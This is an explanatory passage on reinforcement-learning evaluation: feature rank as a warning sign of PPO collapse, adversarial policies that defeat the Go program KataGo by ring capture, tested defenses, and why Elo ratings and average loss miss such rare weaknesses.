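A researcher could have chosen feature rank as a warning sign in advance, because earlier studies had linked it to failure in agents that learn by estimating the value of actions. Choosing the rank that should trigger a warning would have been harder. Rank fell in two games without a collapse in score, and in healthy networks it had no clear relation to how far the policy exceeded PPO's limit. That relation appeared only at very low ranks, in the single digits for Atari. A moderately low rank can even help a network generalize. Some agents that seemed safe may also have stopped training too soon to collapse. With standard settings, the Phoenix agents collapsed when they trained for twice as long.

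These were small networks without normalization layers or weight decay. Leela uses normalization and AlphaZero penalizes large weights, so the results may not carry over to them. Taking the same measurements in Oware would still be a useful test of Neumann and Gros's dormant-neuron explanation.

### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains through self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not inspect the weights.

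The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new adversary exploited a more serious weakness, which the original KataGo also had.

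| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures have standard errors of about 5 and 6 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

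In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring.

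The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned its strategy and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

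Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was the developer's practice positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, because convolutions combine information locally and might judge large rings badly. Each row of the table shows a different adversary.

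| Defense | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All five adversaries captured rings of different shapes and sizes. People handle these variations easily, but a network's learned defense against one often failed against another. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones.

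The defenses made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The transformer's failure suggests that convolutions do not cause the vulnerability, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. The newest KataGo network in their tests dates from May 2024, so the figures do not apply to later versions.

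### Why average results did not reveal the weakness

Ordinary opponents almost never create the position that KataGo misjudges. Suppose it came up in one game out of 10,000 and turned a certain win into a loss. Between evenly matched players, this would lower KataGo's rating by about 0.07 Elo points. A test of 10,000 games without draws has a standard error of about 3.5 points, about 50 times that drop. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the roughly three years that people had used KataGo.

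The average loss can also miss this weakness. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's error in predicting the result was well above its usual level in self-play until the last 40 to 50 moves. A prediction that gives a 99% chance of winning a lost game has a cross-entropy of 4.6 nats, but if only one training position in 100,000 were like this, the average would rise by less than 0.0001 nats. Self-play may also hide the error completely. If neither side knows how to attack a ring of stones, the side that owns it will often win, and the wrong evaluation will match the training target.

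An Elo rating predicts a player's average results against opponents like those in the pool, and it was not designed to measure the worst case. KataGo's high rating reflected real success against ordinary opponents, but it did not show that the program had no simple weaknesses. Still, there were reasons to expect that it had none. In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that results in Go become more transitive as players improve.

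The Elo model also mispredicts how this adversary does against KataGo, because no single rating fits both its games against amateurs and its games against KataGo. The amateur games would give it a low rating and almost no chance of beating KataGo. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo, taken alone, would place it 623 points above KataGo.

Researchers could have planned to train an adversary before anyone knew of the weakness, because the method doesn't require knowing what to look for. Gleave and colleagues had already used it in 2020 on simulated humanoid players. However, it takes a lot of computation and can't prove that a system has no weaknesses. The nine-round defender beat every adversary from the first eight rounds, so the weakness could have seemed fixed until Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat it.
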